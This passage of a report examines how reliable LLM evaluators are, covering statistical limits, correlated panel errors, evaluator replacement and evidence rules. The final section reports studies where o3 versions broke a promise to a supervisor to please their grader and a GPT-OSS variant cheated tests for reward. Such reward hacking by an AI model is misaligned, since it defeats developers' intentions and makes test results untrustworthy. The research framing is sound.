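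The table applies the formula to 100 human labels. The last row shows a hypothetical evaluator that can check schedules with code.

| Case | True pass rate | TPR | TNR | Agreement | 100 human labels become worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short schedules | 60% | 90% | 80% | 86% | 200 |
| Long schedules | 60% | 70% | 80% | 74% | 132 |
| Short schedules by a stronger model | 90% | 90% | 80% | 89% | 145 |
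| Schedules checked with code | 60% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 1,130 |

Only the third case meets the condition, since its agreement (89%) is no higher than the model's score (90%). The limit of two does not apply to the other cases, but the evaluator still saves little on the long schedules. The last row shows the main exception that Dorner and colleagues allow, a task that is much easier to check than to solve. Tools could therefore save far more expert time than collecting more ordinary verdicts would.

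The proof also assumes right-or-wrong verdicts, random sampling and a method without systematic bias. It doesn't cover the restricted estimates by Shen and colleagues, which are systematically biased, but their measured gains are too small to change the conclusion. Dorner and colleagues found that evaluators that give probabilities instead of verdicts do slightly better, and proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with such evaluators.

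In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, right-or-wrong verdicts saved more than half the labels only when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 never saved more than half. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the limit of one half depends on how the evaluator compares with the model it grades, so better evaluators do not remove it if the models they grade improve too.

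### Panels of evaluators with shared errors

If one evaluator is unreliable, a developer might take a majority vote among several. This works well when their errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far from independent the errors of nine models from seven developers were. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

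Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of models' errors and put the average φ into a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine evaluators with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

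The panel chose the correct label on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs. Kohli estimates that nine evaluators with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on three other datasets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer without correct labels would not know which model is best, and using the panel still protects against choosing a bad one.

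Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models' errors were independent. Evaluators in AgentJudgeBench also agreed with each other far more often than their accuracy justified.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because a third of the pairs were those people disagreed on most. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and was worth 1.99 votes. None of the datasets involves long solutions, so errors could be more or less correlated on loan schedules.

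Models from different developers made errors that were almost as correlated (0.39) as those of models from the same developer (about 0.44). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking for written reasoning made the errors slightly more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, but the best reliable one closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting.

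Repeated votes by a single model are even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the test of instruction following, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 8 points, while those that included the correlation missed it by less than 1.

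On Hard2Verify, pooling every objection from several readings worked much better than majority voting, although it still misses any error that every reader overlooks.

### Replacing the evaluator

Developers replace evaluators when a better or cheaper model appears, and a provider may update a model without much notice. Suppose the new evaluator accepts 80% of correct schedules and rejects 95% of incorrect ones. On short schedules it is right 86% of the time, as often as the old one. But it reports a pass rate of 50% instead of 62% on the same schedules. Anyone comparing results from before and after the change would wrongly conclude that performance had dropped sharply.

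Yang and colleagues studied such replacements with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions on three datasets of paired responses. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a clear gain in accuracy in only two comparisons, both between the smallest Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and the next size up. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was clearly more accurate than the one before it.

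The tests compared only overall accuracy, so they don't show that the other replacements left the scores unchanged. The best evaluator also varied by dataset, with GLM-5.1 ahead on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on another general set of paired responses, and a third model on conversations from Chatbot Arena. More accurate evaluators were less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

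A change in the surrounding software can have the same effect as a new model. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate their verdicts, one pair's final accuracy was almost 32 points higher than in the first round. However, their program counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep the evaluator's full logs, along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings. A developer who also stores the old outputs can regrade them with the new evaluator and distinguish a change in the evaluator from a change in the model being tested.

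### Letting an evaluator overrule a majority only with evidence

Another approach limits the effect of the evaluator's errors without changing the evaluator. Suppose a model solves a problem several times and a program returns the most common answer unless the evaluator prefers another. A poor evaluator can then replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. The program can prevent many of these mistakes by requiring evidence for each replacement.

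Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested this with a weak evaluator, DeepSeek-R1 7B, and answers from small models. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, their rule works as follows:

- The majority answer stands by default.
- The evaluator's preferred answer replaces it only if that answer appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority answer does not.
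- If neither appears but a newly derived answer does, the program returns the new one.

For arithmetic, the program returns a newly derived answer with a consistency check. If it cannot read that answer, it returns the majority answer instead. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HotpotQA.

| How the program chooses | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 further questions |
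|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Evaluator's preference | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Evidence rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

The gains are small. The rule got seven more questions right than the evaluator's free choice on GSM8K and five more on HotpotQA, and neither difference is statistically clear. It got twelve more right than the majority vote on GSM8K and six more on HotpotQA, and the evidence for that advantage is somewhat stronger.

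Only the 30 further questions show the unrestricted evaluator doing harm. It got three right, compared with six for the majority vote and eight for the evidence rule. The rule changed eight of the majority's answers, gaining two correct ones and losing none. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the rule before running this test, so it was fair, but differences of a few questions could easily be due to chance.

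On GSM8K, the rule ignores the evaluator's preference and relies on a fresh attempt at the problem, so the gain comes from an extra, checked calculation. That result also doesn't test what the paper's title suggests. On HotpotQA, a phrase can match a document without answering the question, and a correct answer in different words fails the test. For the loan schedule, a comparable rule would let the evaluator overrule the majority's final balance only if a program had recalculated that balance from the bank's records.

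### Which uses can tolerate errors

Expert labels also contain errors, and they take too long to produce for some purposes. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* notes that developers need grades continuously while they train a model, and that disagreement between annotators makes human results hard to reproduce. The RAND pilot found that human grading also costs far more. An LLM evaluator can apply the same criteria to every system, which is harder for a changing group of people.

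A large, slightly biased sample can be more accurate than a small unbiased one. The evaluator's figure of 62% for the short schedules is off by 2 points, and it would take about 600 human labels to get a typical error that small. For the long schedules, the evaluator is off by 10 points, and 24 human labels would typically be as accurate. The choice between automated and human grading can therefore depend entirely on error rates that nobody has measured.

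Grading errors distort rankings less when the evaluator makes them at the same rates for every system. If two models write 60% and 65% of the short schedules correctly, the evaluator reports 62% and 65.5%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. But if the better model uses unusual methods and the evaluator accepts only 80% of its correct schedules, its reported rate falls to 59% and it ranks below the weaker model.

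Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an evaluator solves each problem itself and marks any different answer wrong. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One model gets those 80 and 5 others right, and a second gets the 80 and 15 others right. The evaluator scores the first model at 95 and the second at only 85, reversing their true order, because it marks correct answers wrong on the questions it got wrong itself. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, evaluated real models on that benchmark, it got the order of the ten best badly wrong.

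Removing a known bias does not always improve a ranking. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines corrections for an evaluator's preference for long answers. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length is not a sign of quality. On SummEval, humans also scored longer summaries higher, so the correction made the evaluator worse at picking the best ones.

A system must have a very low failure rate to be certified as safe, and small errors in the evaluator's measured accuracy can hide failures or make them appear where there are none. Suppose a developer believes that the evaluator has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, and corrects the results using those rates. If the TPR is really 92%, a system that fails 3% of the time will appear to fail 0.2% of the time. If the TPR is really 88%, a flawless system will appear to fail 3% of the time.

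Measuring a TPR of 90% to within 2 points takes about 860 outputs that humans have confirmed as correct. Having people check the system directly takes less human work, since 300 randomly chosen outputs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The evaluator is more useful for finding failures. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, it will flag about 80 of them along with 990 sound outputs. People who read these 1,070 outputs will find about 80 failures, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size. But the 20 failures the evaluator missed may all be of one kind, so a clean result from it is not evidence that the system is safe.

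### Grades as a training signal

An evaluator's grades can also serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 5% of its attempts, and the evaluator makes errors at the same rates as it did on long schedules. Out of 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would reward 35 correct ones and 190 incorrect ones, so 84% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

Training can still work if the errors are random, because correct attempts are more likely to be rewarded (70%) than incorrect ones (20%). Consistent errors are more dangerous. If an evaluator checks only the arithmetic within each line of a loan schedule, a schedule that carries forward the wrong balance gets the same reward as a correct one. Training then doesn't favor carrying forward the right balance, and the model may learn to write whatever the evaluator accepts.

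In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to follow the preferences of their grader, meaning any automated process that scores their outputs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

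| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. On 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly favoured the grader over users or developers. There was little or no such trend when the documents described a conflict that did not involve a grader, such as one between users and developers.

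In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a version that had learned to cheat on tests to get rewards. What each model believed the grader preferred shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the released model had further training. The study also did not vary the grader's accuracy, so it does not show that a less accurate grader makes a model more inclined to follow it. It does suggest that grading errors may do more harm as training continues, because a model that adapts to what the grader rewards will also adapt to the grader's mistakes.

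More detailed grades do not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model with seven scores for each reasoning step, including one for logic and one for factual support, and found no clear improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that combining the scores into a single reward lost the detail.

A developer may not notice the problem from test scores. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Testing the trained model with the same evaluator that supplied its rewards will therefore miss the errors the model learned from that evaluator.
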